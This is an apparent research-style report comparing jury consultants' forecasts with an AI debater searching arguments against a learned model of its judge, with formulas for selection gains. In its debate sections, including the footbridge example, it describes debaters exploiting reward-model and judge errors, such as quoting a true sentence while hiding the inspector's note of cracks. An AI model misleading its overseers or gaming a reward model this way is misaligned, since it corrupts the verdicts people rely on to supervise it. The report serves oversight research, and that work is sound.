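# Searching for arguments against a learned model of the judge, compared with predicting and picking jurors

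## What is being compared?

Debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems whose work people cannot check unaided. Two AI systems argue over a question, and a judge, either a person or a weaker AI system, decides which one won. The judge usually knows less than the debaters. Supporters hope that each debater will expose the other's mistakes, so that the judge reaches the right answer more often than it would alone.

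An AI debater could use a model of its judge, built from past verdicts, to score thousands of draft arguments and deliver the one with the highest score. American jury trials may give a hint of how much this would help. Since the early 1970s, some trial lawyers have hired social scientists to forecast how prospective jurors will vote and to advise on which of them to remove.

### Picking a jury

A court first questions a panel of prospective jurors, a stage lawyers call voir dire. The judge removes anyone who cannot legally count as impartial. Each side's lawyers may then use peremptory challenges, or strikes, to remove a limited number of others without giving a reason.

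*Judge Brady*, a page from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Indiana, describes how one federal judge runs jury selection in criminal cases. The court calls 35 to 40 prospective jurors, whose questionnaires the lawyers can read one business day before the trial. The judge questions the panel, the lawyers add limited questions, and both sides get time to confer with their clients. The two sides then take turns striking one person at a time until the court has twelve jurors and two alternates. The government has six strikes and the defence ten, the numbers set by the federal rules for non-capital felonies, as the court in *United States v. Paitsel* noted. Each side gets one more for the alternates. Even the defence can therefore remove fewer than a third of the panel, and neither side can choose a particular person to serve.

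Lawyers usually pick jurors quickly and with little information. Hannaford-Agor and Moffett (2023), in *Voir Dire Practices in U.S. Courts*, collected 5,681 reports of jury trials from judges and lawyers. The median voir dire took two hours. In more than half of the trials, the lawyers received the list of names only on the day of voir dire, and only 2 or 3% of trials used a written questionnaire tailored to the case. The number of strikes varies widely by state. In felony trials without a possible death sentence, Arizona allows none and New Jersey allows 20 per side.

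A paid jury consultant tries to improve on the lawyers' guesses. *Scientific Jury Selection* (Diamond, 1990) describes the usual method. The consultant surveys the public by telephone about the crime in question, looks for characteristics that go with one verdict or the other, and uses them to predict how each prospective juror will react to the evidence. The lawyers act on that forecast once, and they can check it only against the verdict, when the trial is over. The people they struck never vote, so nobody learns whether striking them was a mistake. Some consultants also rehearse a case before a mock jury. This is closer to searching among arguments, but every version they try needs live people to hear it.

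### Debate and its judge

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed the basic form of the game in *AI safety via debate*. Both debaters see a question, and each states an answer. They take turns making short statements up to a limit. A human judge reads the exchange and picks the winner, and whatever one debater gains the other loses. The proposal depends on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie, and Irving and colleagues say that only experiments can show where this holds.

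In their version the debaters choose their own answers and may even agree. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) instead assigned the debaters opposing answers, one right and one wrong. This is closer to a trial, where lawyers argue for whichever side hired them. Khan and colleagues also compared debate with consultancy (unrelated to jury consultants), in which one AI system argues for one answer unopposed. Experiments with debate have given mixed results, and the kind of judge seems to matter. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) states one such finding in its title.

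Designers of debate worry about the judge's weak spots because the verdict serves as the reward during training, so a debater that wins becomes more likely to argue the same way next time. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) point out in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that endorsing a bad answer does more damage than rejecting a good one, because it reinforces flawed reasoning rather than just withholding a reward. Irving and colleagues had a similar fear about human judges, who tend to rate an argument by whether they already believe its conclusion. Skilled debaters would probably learn to use that tendency, for better or worse.

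### A learned model of the judge

Human judges are slow and expensive, so Irving and colleagues suggested training another model, a learned judge model, to predict their verdicts and letting it decide most debates. They expected this to be feasible because judging a debate should be easier than taking part in one. The standard example of a learned judge model is the reward model that developers use to train chatbots.

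Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, used the recipe to teach simulated robots and players of video games. A person looks at two short clips of behaviour and says which is better. After hundreds or thousands of such choices, a neural network learns to give every clip a score $r$, so that the scores account for the choices. With arguments in place of clips, the network assigns this probability to the judge preferring argument $A$ to argument $B$:

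$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\,r(B) - r(A)}}$$

This is the Bradley–Terry model, which *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes as the basis of the canonical reward model. If the two scores are equal, the formula gives each argument a 50% chance. A one-point lead gives the higher-scoring argument a 73% chance, and a three-point lead gives it 95%. Training adjusts the network to make the choices people actually made as probable as possible. Only the gaps between scores affect the predictions, so adding five points to every argument's score would change nothing. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings gives the odds of a win.

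The data record what people preferred. Truth gets into the scores only to the extent that people prefer true arguments.

A debater can use such a model in two main ways. The simpler is best-of-n, in which the debater writes n drafts, scores them all and delivers the top one. Khan and colleagues did this with 16 drafts. They prompted a language model, GPT-4-Turbo, to pick the most persuasive draft, rather than fitting a model to past verdicts. Like the judge, GPT-4-Turbo could not see the story under debate. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) used up to 60,000 drafts in one experiment on chatbot answers. Best-of-n doesn't change the system that writes the drafts, so the debater has to repeat the whole search for each new argument.

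The alternative is reinforcement learning. The system writes something, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the system's parameters to make high-scoring outputs more likely. This cycle often repeats for thousands of steps. Each step starts where the last one ended, so after training even the system's first draft reflects the search, and the system can drift a long way from its original style of writing. Researchers measure this distance as KL divergence.

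### Score, verdict and truth

Three things matter here: the score the model gives an argument, the verdict the real judge would reach after hearing it, and the correct answer to the question. Model error is the gap between the score and the verdict, and judge error is the gap between the verdict and the correct answer.

Suppose the question is whether a footbridge can safely hold 20 people or 30. The debaters have the inspector's report and the judge does not. The right answer is 20, and one debater has to argue for 30.

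That debater might fill its argument with exact quotations from the report about paint, drainage and the weather on the day of the visit. In past debates the winners quoted more than the losers, so the model gives this draft a high score. The draft has exploited model error, and the debater loses when the real judge notices that none of the quotations relates to weight and votes for 20.

Now suppose it quotes a single true sentence, that 30 people stood on the bridge during a test and it held, and leaves out the next sentence, in which the inspector records new cracks. The model predicts that this will persuade the judge. It does, and the judge votes for 30. Here the model was right and the judge was wrong, so the draft has exploited judge error. (An opponent who reads out the missing sentence might undo the damage.)

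Both drafts get high scores, so the score can't distinguish them. A debater whose search mostly finds drafts like the one with the irrelevant quotations will do worse with the real judge than the scores predict. Drafts like the one about the test will win debates that the debater should lose. A debater arguing for 20 could also use the same search to find the clearest honest explanation, which exploits no error. A rise in a debater's win rate therefore doesn't by itself show that anyone has been fooled.

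Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, treat the two errors separately. A developer would have to show that human judgement has limited systematic error relative to reality, and that the simulated judge has limited systematic error relative to the human. They set random errors aside because these should average out during training. That is reasonable for a judge who makes occasional mistakes, but less reassuring for a fixed model, which will give the same bad argument the same high score every time a search finds it.

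Experiments differ in whether they can detect model error or judge error. Gao and colleagues used a large reward model in place of human judges and trained smaller models to imitate it, so they could measure model error but had no correct answers against which to measure judge error. Irving and colleagues ran a small test with handwritten digits that could detect only judge error. The judge was an image classifier that saw only a few pixels of each digit. The debaters searched directly against it, with 10,000 simulated continuations for every move, so there was no model error to exploit. The classifier's mistakes showed little pattern when the pixels were chosen at random. When a dishonest debater chose some of them, the successful lies clustered on the digits 8 and 9. This kind of systematic judge error is a quirk, which a search can exploit repeatedly.

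### The procedures side by side

| | Jury selection | Search against a learned judge model |
|---|---|---|
| What is selected | People, by removing a few | Arguments, by keeping or reinforcing the best |
| Number of candidates | 35 to 40 in the Indiana procedure | 16 drafts for Khan and colleagues, up to 60,000 for Gao and colleagues |
| Information used | Questionnaires, brief answers in court, sometimes a survey of the public | Many past choices by the judge or a stand-in, plus the full text of every draft |
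| Chances to learn from feedback | One verdict, after the strikes are final | A score for every draft, and fresh verdicts if the judge supplies them |
| What the other side may do | Strike jurors too, then present its own case | Reply to the argument in a debate, nothing in a consultancy |

Striking a juror changes who decides the case without changing the case itself, while a debater normally has to take the judge it gets and changes what that judge hears. The top row makes this difference easy to miss.

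### Two senses of "adaptive"

People sometimes call a searching debater adaptive, which can mean two things. One is that the debater adapts to a frozen model of the judge. It tries a draft, gets a score from the model, and tries another, and it may do this a million times without the real judge reading any of the drafts. The search can only be as good as the model, which learned from arguments written before the search began. The scores become less trustworthy as the drafts grow less like those arguments.

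In the other sense, the model adapts. The real judge rates some of the new arguments, and the developer retrains the model on those verdicts before continuing the search. Christiano and colleagues tested what happens without this step by collecting all the human-style feedback at the start of training. On the video game Pong, the resulting player sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which led to endless rallies. Feedback throughout training prevented this kind of exploitation. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of collecting new preferences, retraining and searching with chatbot answers, again using a larger model in place of people. Exploitation of the reward model tended to shrink each round, though a little remained after the fourth.

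Fresh verdicts correct model error but not judge error, because they come from the same judge with the same quirks. If the judge in the footbridge case keeps falling for quotations with the awkward sentence cut off, the retrained model will predict this, and the next search will produce more such quotations. The same updating that protects a developer from a bad reward model could therefore make a dishonest debater more effective.

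Jury selection allows almost nothing like either kind of adaptation. A consultant cannot rerun a trial with different strikes to see which set works best, and the next trial brings different jurors and evidence. Diamond reviewed the research on these consultants and credited them with only modest success. The disputed inference is that if jury consultants gain little from predicting jurors, an AI debater that models its judge will gain little too.

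## How well can experts predict and pick jurors?

Social scientists first helped to pick a jury in 1972, for the trial of the Harrisburg Seven. Federal prosecutors had accused Philip Berrigan and six other antiwar activists of plotting to destroy draft records and kidnap Henry Kissinger. The sociologist Jay Schulman suspected that the government had chosen to hold the trial in Harrisburg, Pennsylvania, because the city was conservative. As Cleary recounts in *Scientific Jury Selection: History, Practice, and Controversy*, Schulman and several colleagues volunteered to help the defence and surveyed more than 1,000 residents. About eight in ten registered voters held views unfavourable to the defendants. The team worked out which kinds of people were most and least likely to sympathise, and the lawyers used this profile to decide whom to strike. The jury could not agree on most of the charges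 and convicted only on a minor one, smuggling letters out of prison.

More political trials followed, and then commercial lawsuits. One estimate put the trial consulting industry at over 400 firms and $400 million by 1999. Cox (2026) reports in *Jury consulting booms in the Carolinas* that demand is still rising and that some lawyers there won't go to trial without a consultant. Besides surveying the public, consultants may write questionnaires, watch how prospective jurors behave in court, look up their public records or drive past their homes. They now rely more on people's attitudes than on age, sex or occupation. Many also advise on witnesses and opening statements, and test parts of a case on focus groups.

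The Harrisburg result can't show that the survey worked, though it was good advertising. Nobody held the trial again with a jury that the lawyers had picked by instinct, and the prosecution may simply have had a weak case. The same problem affects every success that consultants report. Cleary points out that a client who can pay for a consultant can usually pay for better lawyers too. Consultants also do their research for private clients, but Heise and Heise (2026) argue in *Jury Consultants and Empirical Social Science* that this should not exempt the research from demands for transparency.

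Academic reviewers have been lukewarm about scientific jury selection. In 1990, Diamond credited the method with modest success but reported that researchers had found no profile of a good juror for either side that held from one case to the next. About two decades later, *The Utility of Scientific Jury Selection* concluded that the method may have some use, but that the existing studies were too flawed to give a clear answer.

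### What jurors' traits predict

Researchers often report how much of the variation in verdicts jurors' traits explain. This figure is the square of a correlation, so it can make a useful forecast look worthless. Suppose that half of a group of jurors will vote each way, and that a forecaster assigns half of them to each side. If the forecasts have a correlation of $r$ with the votes, the share of jurors the forecaster gets right is

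$$\frac{1 + r}{2}$$

Cleary cites studies from around 1990 which found that jurors' traits explain between 5% and 15% of the variation in verdicts. In the evenly split group, a forecaster would be right about 61% of the time at 5% (a correlation of 0.22) and about 69% of the time at 15% (a correlation of 0.39), compared with 50% for a coin flip.

Some summaries confuse the share of variation explained with the share of verdicts predicted correctly. Oostinga and Willmott (2017), in a factbook entry on scientific jury selection, write that demographic traits alone accurately predict as little as 2% of verdicts. Random guessing would get about half right, so they presumably mean 2% of the variation, which would correspond to about 57% correct forecasts.

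Hepburn (1980), in *The Objective Reality of Evidence and the Utility of Systematic Jury Selection*, tested how much jurors' traits matter once the strength of the evidence is taken into account. Interviewers visited 305 people drawn at random from the list of registered voters in St. Louis County, Missouri. They recorded nine background traits and asked about attitudes to the police and to punishment. Each person then read a six-page summary of a real trial in which a young black man was accused of murdering a police officer and his lawyers argued that the police had falsified the evidence. About 37% voted guilty, 50% voted not guilty and the rest could not decide.

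The nine traits together explained 8% of the variation in verdicts, and only age and military service were statistically significant predictors. Each attitude scale had a correlation of about 0.3 with the verdict. Race and education predicted some of the attitudes but not the verdict, so a consultant who surveys people to find out which groups hold unfriendly attitudes, and then strikes members of those groups, could be striking jurors for traits that don't predict how they will vote.

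After voting, the readers rated how much each piece of evidence helped the prosecution or the defence. When Hepburn added these ratings, the full model explained 54% of the variation, and the attitudes accounted for less than 2% of the explained variation.

The differences between jurors mattered in this study, because everybody read the same evidence but interpreted it differently. People who trusted the police found the prosecution's evidence stronger, and Hepburn concludes that attitudes affect the verdict mainly by this route. One weakness is that people rated the evidence after choosing a verdict, so some of the 54% may reflect people justifying their choice.

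A simple model helps to show why studies of this kind give such different percentages. Suppose a juror's leaning $V$ is the sum of the strength of the evidence $E$, the juror's own disposition $J$, and everything else, $\varepsilon$. If these are independent, their variances add up:

$$\operatorname{Var}(V) = \operatorname{Var}(E) + \operatorname{Var}(J) + \operatorname{Var}(\varepsilon)$$

In a study with one written case, $\operatorname{Var}(E)$ is zero because every juror sees the same evidence. If jurors' traits explain 15% of the variation in that study, they would explain only 7.5% across a set of cases in which differences in the evidence doubled the total variation, even though the jurors would be just as predictable within each case. Researchers therefore need many trials to compare the effects of evidence and jurors.

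### Juries and evidence in real trials

*A Multidimensional Examination of Jury Composition, Trial Outcomes, and Attorney Preferences* (Lehmann and Smith, 2013) used data from 351 felony trials in Los Angeles, Phoenix's Maricopa County, the Bronx and Washington, D.C. Jurors filled in questionnaires about themselves and their opinions before deliberation. The judge in each trial rated the evidence on a seven-point scale from strongly favouring the prosecution to strongly favouring the defence. This measure of the evidence is better than Hepburn's because the judge did not vote on the verdict.

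Lehmann and Smith first compared jurors who had heard the same case. Jurors with higher incomes and jurors who called themselves religious leaned towards the prosecution, and black jurors leaned towards the defence. Most of these differences were small. An extra $10,000 of income moved a juror's reading of the evidence by 0.03 points on a seven-point scale, and the gap between black jurors and others was roughly 0.25 to 0.35 points.

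In their fullest model of the verdicts, the make-up of the jury accounted for 39% of the explained variation in convictions, and the judge's view of the evidence for 43%. For acquittals the figures were 33% and 44%. By this measure the evidence matters more, but not by much. To match the effect of a large change in the evidence (two standard deviations), a court would have to replace three to six of the twelve jurors with jurors of another race, or change the jury's average income by $16,000 to $46,000.

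These are shares of the variation that the model explains, so they should not be compared with the 5 to 15% in the older studies, which is a share of all the variation. They may also be too high. The fullest model had dozens of variables and covered only 93 trials. In it, a $10,000 rise in a jury's average income went with a 64% fall in the expected number of acquittals, which is hard to reconcile with the tiny effect of income on individual jurors. Lehmann and Smith suspect that at least one of the model's estimates for race fits the small sample too closely. Juries with different members may also have differed in the cases they heard or the skill of the lawyers, in ways that the judge's ratings missed.

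Other work finds a larger gap between the influence of the evidence and that of the jurors. Hepburn describes a study of former jurors by Michael Saks and colleagues, in which the strength of the evidence had more than seven times as much influence on verdicts as attitudes did. Bornstein and Greene (2011) review the research in *Jury Decision Making* and call the evidence the most powerful determinant of jurors' verdicts. They add that judges agree with the jury's verdict in roughly 75 to 80% of trials. Juries with very different members would presumably agree with each other about as often, so the choice of jurors could plausibly matter in perhaps a quarter of verdicts.

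### What lawyers get right and wrong

Lehmann and Smith also checked whether lawyers know which jurors favour them. Before the verdict, the lawyers on both sides rated how adequate the jury selection was. Lehmann and Smith treated a high rating as a sign that the lawyer liked the jury. This is plausible, but a lawyer might also give a high rating because the judge allowed plenty of questions.

The lawyers were right about income, as prosecutors gave higher ratings when the jury was richer and defence lawyers gave lower ones. Defence lawyers also preferred juries with more women, although women in the sample rated the prosecutor's skill more highly and leaned slightly towards the prosecution. Lehmann and Smith count this preference as a mistake, but that is debatable because juries with more women were, if anything, a little more lenient in their verdicts. The results on race were too imprecise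 to settle much, but in some models prosecutors seemed to prefer juries with more black members, which would be against their interests.

In a 1991 experiment that Cleary cites, trial lawyers did no better than undergraduates at selecting jurors. Long experience may not help much, since lawyers don't find out how the people they struck would have voted.

In the 1970s, Hans Zeisel and Shari Diamond had three juries watch each of a series of real trials, with the cooperation of three federal judges. The three were the actual jury, a jury picked at random from the pool without questioning, and a jury of the people whom the two sides had struck. By finding out how the struck jurors would have voted, Zeisel and Diamond could estimate what a jury chosen without any strikes would have decided. They reported in 1978 that the strikes had probably affected the verdict in a minority of the trials. The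 lawyers' performance was erratic, and some struck about as many jurors who favored their side as jurors who opposed it.

This study is the closest anyone has come to rerunning a trial with a different jury. But it covered only a few trials, and the people on the extra juries knew that their votes would not send anyone to prison. It also tested lawyers' use of strikes rather than consultants' forecasts. *Beyond Fantasy and Nightmare* (Diamond, 2006) describes such shadow juries as a rarely used method, probably because they cost so much.

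### Three consultants and two algorithms

The clearest test of consultants' forecasts is *Predicting Juror Predisposition Using Machine Learning* (2026), in which Murthy, Krishnamaneni and colleagues compared three professional jury consultants with two standard machine-learning methods. They were responding to a small body of research with mixed findings. They cite a 2006 article by Richard Seltzer as one of the earlier works that questioned whether consultants do better than chance or lawyers' intuition.

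Murthy and colleagues recruited 410 mock jurors online. Each juror filled in a questionnaire about their background, experience and attitudes, then read a summary of a wrongful-termination lawsuit and decided for the plaintiff (the dismissed employee), for the defence or for neither. The three consultants read the completed questionnaires and the case materials, then separately labelled every juror as leaning towards the plaintiff or the defence, without seeing any verdicts. The study used their majority vote as the consultants' forecast.

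The algorithms learned from the questionnaires and verdicts of 273 of the jurors. One was a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, each built from a different sample of the data. The other was k-nearest neighbours, which finds the past jurors whose answers are most similar to the new juror's and predicts their majority verdict. Both were then tested on the remaining 137 jurors, whose verdicts had not been used in training.

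The consultants got 69.3% of these jurors right, the random forest 81.8% and nearest neighbours 79.6%. To judge how good these figures are, it helps to know how the jurors split, because a forecaster who always says "plaintiff" scores well if most jurors favour the plaintiff. The published results give the split indirectly. They include precision, the share of "plaintiff" forecasts that were right, and recall, the share of plaintiff jurors whom the forecaster identified. If $T$ is the number of plaintiff jurors identified, then

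$$\text{errors} = T\left(\frac{1}{\text{precision}} + \frac{1}{\text{recall}} - 2\right)$$

The consultants made 42 errors, with a precision of 0.720 and a recall of 0.756, which means they correctly identified $T = 59$ plaintiff jurors. Dividing $T$ by the recall gives 78 plaintiff jurors, leaving 59 defence jurors. The figures for both algorithms give the same split.

| Forecaster | Plaintiff jurors identified (of 78) | Defence jurors identified (of 59) | Accuracy | Correlation with verdict |
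|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "plaintiff" | 78 | 0 | 56.9% | None |
| Consultants' majority vote | 59 | 36 | 69.3% | 0.37 |
| Nearest neighbours | 69 | 40 | 79.6% | 0.58 |
| Random forest | 67 | 45 | 81.8% | 0.63 |

Always guessing "plaintiff" would have been right for 78 jurors. The consultants were right for 95, and a gain of 17 would arise by luck only about 3% of the time. The random forest was right for 112, twice the consultants' gain. The consultants' correlation of 0.37 means that their predictions explained 14% of the variation in verdicts, near the top of the range in the older studies. The random forest explained 39%, so the jurors were much more predictable than the consultants' results suggest.

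Murthy and colleagues suggest that the consultants did worse because people struggle to combine many weak clues consistently. Inconsistency between the experts can't be the main explanation, because they mostly agreed. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that discounts matches due to chance, was 0.76 among the consultants. The kappa between their majority vote and the jurors' actual verdicts was only 0.37, calculated from the table. The consultants seem to have shared a theory about which people favour plaintiffs, and it was only partly right. Adding a fourth or fifth consultant who shared it would not have helped much.

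The algorithms also had an advantage that Murthy and colleagues' phrase "identical informational constraints" tends to hide. Everyone saw the same questionnaires, but only the algorithms had seen how 273 other people voted in the same case. In a real trial, a consultant who had surveyed the public would have similar data. The result may therefore be stronger evidence about the value of several hundred past verdicts than about the consultants' insight. In this report's terms, the random forest is a small learned model of the judge, but it predicts how different people react to one fixed case, whereas a debater's model would have to predict how one judge reacts to different arguments.

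Nearly all of the random forest's accuracy came from the attitude questions, and adding race and gender didn't change it. The most informative question was whether diversity initiatives unfairly advantage certain groups. Another informative question was which side would have a harder time convincing the juror in an employment discrimination case. This is close to asking for the verdict in advance. With a random half of the attitude questions, the random forest still averaged 71.4% accuracy, slightly above the consultants with the full questionnaire.

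All of this comes from one written summary of one civil case. The participants volunteered online rather than answering a summons, and they never deliberated. The consultants could not question anybody or watch their reactions, and they might say that their skill lies in doing so. Murthy and colleagues say they excluded jurors who chose "neither", yet the 273 jurors used for training and the 137 used for testing add up to all 410 participants, so it is unclear whether they did. If they did, every forecaster had an easier task than a real jury pool would pose, because the people who are hardest to classify were gone.

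### Three reasons for weak effects

A consultant can change few verdicts for any of three reasons, and only one of them concerns skill.

The consultant may predict badly. This is the explanation sceptics usually have in mind, and the 2026 study gives it some support. The consultants misjudged 42 of 137 jurors, while an algorithm with the same questionnaires and some past verdicts misjudged 25. Better methods or more data could reduce such errors.

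The jurors may also hardly differ in the ways that matter. If the defendant confessed on video and all 40 people in the pool would vote to convict, even a perfect forecast wouldn't help the defence, because no juror would be a better choice than another. Neither experience nor a larger survey can change this limit, which is set by the strength of the evidence. Judges and juries agree often, which suggests that many trials are fairly close to this situation.

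Finally, even if jurors do differ and the consultant can predict them perfectly, the rules give the client only a handful of strikes, and the other side uses its own to remove the jurors the client most wants. *Achieving Diversity on the Jury* (2009) found that the two sides' strikes in 277 civil trials cancelled out in their effect on the jury's racial and ethnic make-up.

A study that looks only at verdicts can't separate these explanations. If juries picked with a consultant's help convict about as often as other juries, the consultant may be a poor judge of people, or may be an excellent one who had only six strikes in a case with overwhelming evidence. Zeisel and Diamond's shadow juries came closer to separating them, because the struck jurors' votes show both whether the lawyers struck the right jurors and whether the strikes made any difference. Murthy and colleagues measured only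 the quality of prediction, not its effect on a trial.

The distinction matters for an AI debater because it isn't limited to a fixed number of strikes. A jury consultant who could keep replacing jurors until the pool ran out would gain much more from a correlation of 0.37, or even 0.2, than one who can remove only six people. Weak effects on verdicts therefore don't measure how predictable people are.

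### Do close cases leave more room?

A defender of jury consultants could say that averages over all trials are the wrong measure, since clients hire consultants for cases that could go either way. Kalven and Zeisel proposed a similar idea in their 1966 book on a large study of American juries. Their idea, now known as the liberation hypothesis, is that ambiguous evidence frees jurors to follow their own sentiments.

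A juror's disposition affects the vote more when the evidence is evenly balanced than when it is strong. Suppose that a disposition multiplies the odds of a vote to convict by 1.65. It would raise the chance of that vote from 50% to 62% if the evidence were evenly balanced, but only from 95% to 97% if the evidence strongly favoured conviction. Deliberation may then magnify the difference. According to Bornstein and Greene, the side with a majority at the start of deliberation wins in about 90% of trials, so replacing one or two jurors on an evenly divided jury could determine which side has that majority.

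There is also some indirect empirical support. Boehm (1968), cited by Hepburn, found that 62% of mock jurors' verdicts fitted the evidence whatever the juror's level of authoritarianism, while the other 38% did not. In a simulated rape trial, Hubert Feild (1978) found that attitudes added significantly to the prediction of verdicts even after accounting for the evidence, contrary to Hepburn's finding in the murder case. Neither result shows that the closeness of the case made the difference, since rape trials may simply engage stronger attitudes.

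However, Bornstein and Greene argue that jury trials are close cases by definition, because the parties settle or drop the others. If so, studies of real trials already measure close cases, and easy ones can't explain the modest effects they find. Bornstein and Greene's claim is probably too strong, since the judges who rated cases for Lehmann and Smith saw plenty of variation in the evidence, and a defendant may insist on a trial even when the case looks hopeless. Even so, it means consultants can't assume much larger effects in the cases they take.

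The lawsuit in the 2026 study was fairly close, with 57% of the test jurors siding with the plaintiff, and the consultants still misjudged three jurors in ten. A good forecast has more influence on the verdict in a close case, but it is no more accurate. Consultants would also need to recognise close cases before the trial, and when Diamond reviewed the field, nobody had found a way to identify the cases in which their methods would help.

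## How much can be gained by choosing the best of many candidates?

Striking jurors and searching for arguments are both selection problems. In each, someone forecasts how every candidate would turn out and keeps the ones with the best forecasts. If forecasts and outcomes roughly follow a normal distribution (the bell curve), the average gain depends only on how accurate the forecasts are, how much the candidates' actual outcomes vary, and how many candidates there are.

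### The formula

Suppose a debater writes $n$ independent drafts. Each draft would have some real effect $X$ on the judge, such as raising the judge's confidence in the debater's answer by a few points. Across drafts, $X$ has mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. The learned judge model scores each draft. Let $Z$ be that score in standard units, so that $Z = 2$ means two standard deviations above the mean score, and let $\rho$ be the correlation between $Z$ and $X$.

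If scores and effects are jointly normal, the average effect of drafts with a given score lies on a straight line:

$$E[X \mid Z = z] = \mu + \rho\,\sigma\,z$$

For example, if $\rho = 0.5$, drafts that score two standard deviations above average will do one standard deviation better than average in front of the judge.

The debater delivers the draft with the highest score. Write $m_n$ for the expected value of the largest of $n$ independent draws from a standard normal distribution. The winning draft has a score of $m_n$ on average, and putting this into the straight line gives

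$$\text{expected gain} = \rho \times \sigma \times m_n$$

The debater does no better than picking a draft at random when $\rho$ is 0, and always finds the draft that would work best when $\rho$ is 1.

The winner will usually disappoint anyone who takes its score literally. Gao and colleagues consider a score that equals the real effect plus independent normal noise. Part of the winner's lead is then luck, and the share that is real is

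$$\frac{\operatorname{Var}(\text{effect})}{\operatorname{Var}(\text{effect}) + \operatorname{Var}(\text{noise})} = \rho^2$$

At $\rho = 0.37$ the share is 14%, so a draft that scores ten points above average would do only 1.4 points better than average with the real judge. The real effect still rises with the score, so a larger search would never hurt if this kind of noise were the only problem.

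### What a larger search adds

The blog post *Order statistics for normal distributions* (2022) gives an exact integral for the expected value of any draw in a ranked sample. For the largest draw it becomes

$$m_n = n \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} x\,\Phi(x)^{n-1}\,\phi(x)\,dx$$

Here $\phi(x)$ is the height of the bell curve at $x$ and $\Phi(x)$ is the share of the curve below $x$. Any of the $n$ draws could be the largest, and a draw at $x$ is the largest only if the other $n-1$ all fall below it. *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* (Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues, 2024) gives a simpler formula that works for samples of up to a hundred million: $m_n \approx (0.2069 \ln(\ln n) + 0.942)^4$.

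Another way to measure a search is by its KL divergence. For each possible output, take the logarithm of how much more likely the search has made it, then average over the outputs that the search actually delivers. For best-of-n, Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, proves that this distance is at most

$$\mathrm{KL} = \ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

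and that it equals this value when scores vary continuously and no two outputs share a score.

The KL divergence also limits the gain. Suppose that a quantity has a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$ before the search, and that the search moves the outputs by $K$ nats. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, show that for every positive number $t$,

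$$\text{gain} \le \frac{K}{t} + \frac{t\sigma^2}{2}$$

The right-hand side is smallest at $t = \sqrt{2K}/\sigma$, which gives a ceiling of $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$. This ceiling applies to the real effect on the judge as well as to the score, so a debater can't exceed it even with a perfect judge model.

| Candidates ($n$) | Expected largest draw ($m_n$) | KL in nats | Ceiling, in units of $\sigma$ | Gain at $\rho = 0.37$, in units of $\sigma$ |
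|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1.63 | 1.57 | 1.77 | 0.60 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 1.84 | 1.92 | 0.65 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 5.91 | 3.44 | 1.20 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 8.21 | 4.05 | 1.43 |

Going from 16 drafts, the number Khan and colleagues used, to 10,000 takes 625 times as much computation but only about doubles the gain. By the shortcut formula, a hundred million drafts would raise $m_n$ only to about 5.7.

Accuracy ($\rho$) and spread ($\sigma$) matter more than the number of drafts ($n$), because the gain is proportional to each of them. If a debater with 16 drafts improved its judge model from $\rho = 0.37$ to $\rho = 0.63$, it would gain as much as if it had kept the old model and written about 450 drafts. Doubling $\sigma$, perhaps by writing drafts that take different approaches, would double the gain at any $n$.

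With a perfect judge model, best-of-n would reach 92 to 95% of the ceiling in every row of the table, where the ceiling is the most that any method could achieve for the same KL divergence. Reinforcement learning can reach much larger KL divergences. At 50 nats the ceiling would be $10\sigma$, if the normal distribution held that far out. But Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning needs much more KL divergence than best-of-n to achieve the same improvement, so a long training run may fall far short of its ceiling.

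Real language models seem to follow this arithmetic fairly well over a wide range. Aouad and colleagues ran best-of-n with up to 8,192 chatbot answers per question, using a large reward model in place of people, and concluded that the process resembles choosing among independent normal draws on the basis of noisy comparisons. (They also found that the amount of training data limits the gain, which the next section takes up.)

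### Six strikes from a panel of 24

The same arithmetic works for a jury. In a hypothetical trial, 12 jurors must be chosen from a panel of 24, and each side can strike six people. One side first strikes the six people it expects to be most hostile. The other then strikes six of the remaining people at random.

The lowest quarter of a normal distribution averages 1.27 standard deviations below the mean. Removing six such people raises the average forecast for the 18 who remain by

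$$\frac{6 \times 1.27}{18} \approx 0.42$$

standard deviations. (The exact figure for a panel of only 24 is nearer 0.41.) The jurors' real leanings shift by $\rho$ times as much, or $0.42\rho$. The random strikes don't change the average in expectation, although the order matters a little. If they came first, the skilled side would be removing 6 of 18 people and the shift would be about $0.52\rho$.

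The skilled side moves the jury's average leaning by 0.16 standard deviations at $\rho = 0.37$, the correlation between the consultants' forecasts and mock jurors' verdicts, and by 0.27 at the random forest's 0.63. Both correlations come from yes-or-no forecasts of yes-or-no verdicts, so they probably understate how closely the forecasts track the strength of people's leanings.

If a court drew juries at random from this pool, their average leanings would have a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{12}$, or 0.29, so a shift of 0.16 is a little over half a standard deviation. Using the consultants' forecasts would therefore move a typical jury to about the 70th percentile of random juries. This could decide a close case, but it probably wouldn't decide most cases.

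Suppose that the other side forecasts equally well and strikes the six people it most fears. The expected shift is then zero, whether $\rho$ is 0.37 or 0.9, so verdicts across many such trials would show no overall tilt towards either side. Each side's consultant still helps its client, because a side that went back to striking at random would lose 0.16 standard deviations.

### A thousand arguments

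At the same correlation of 0.37, a debater that picks the best of 1,000 drafts gains 1.20 standard deviations. This is more than seven times the 0.16 from jury selection, but the two figures aren't directly comparable because their units differ. The debater's gain is in standard deviations of effect among its own drafts for the same answer, while the jury selection figure is in standard deviations of leaning among people in a jury pool.

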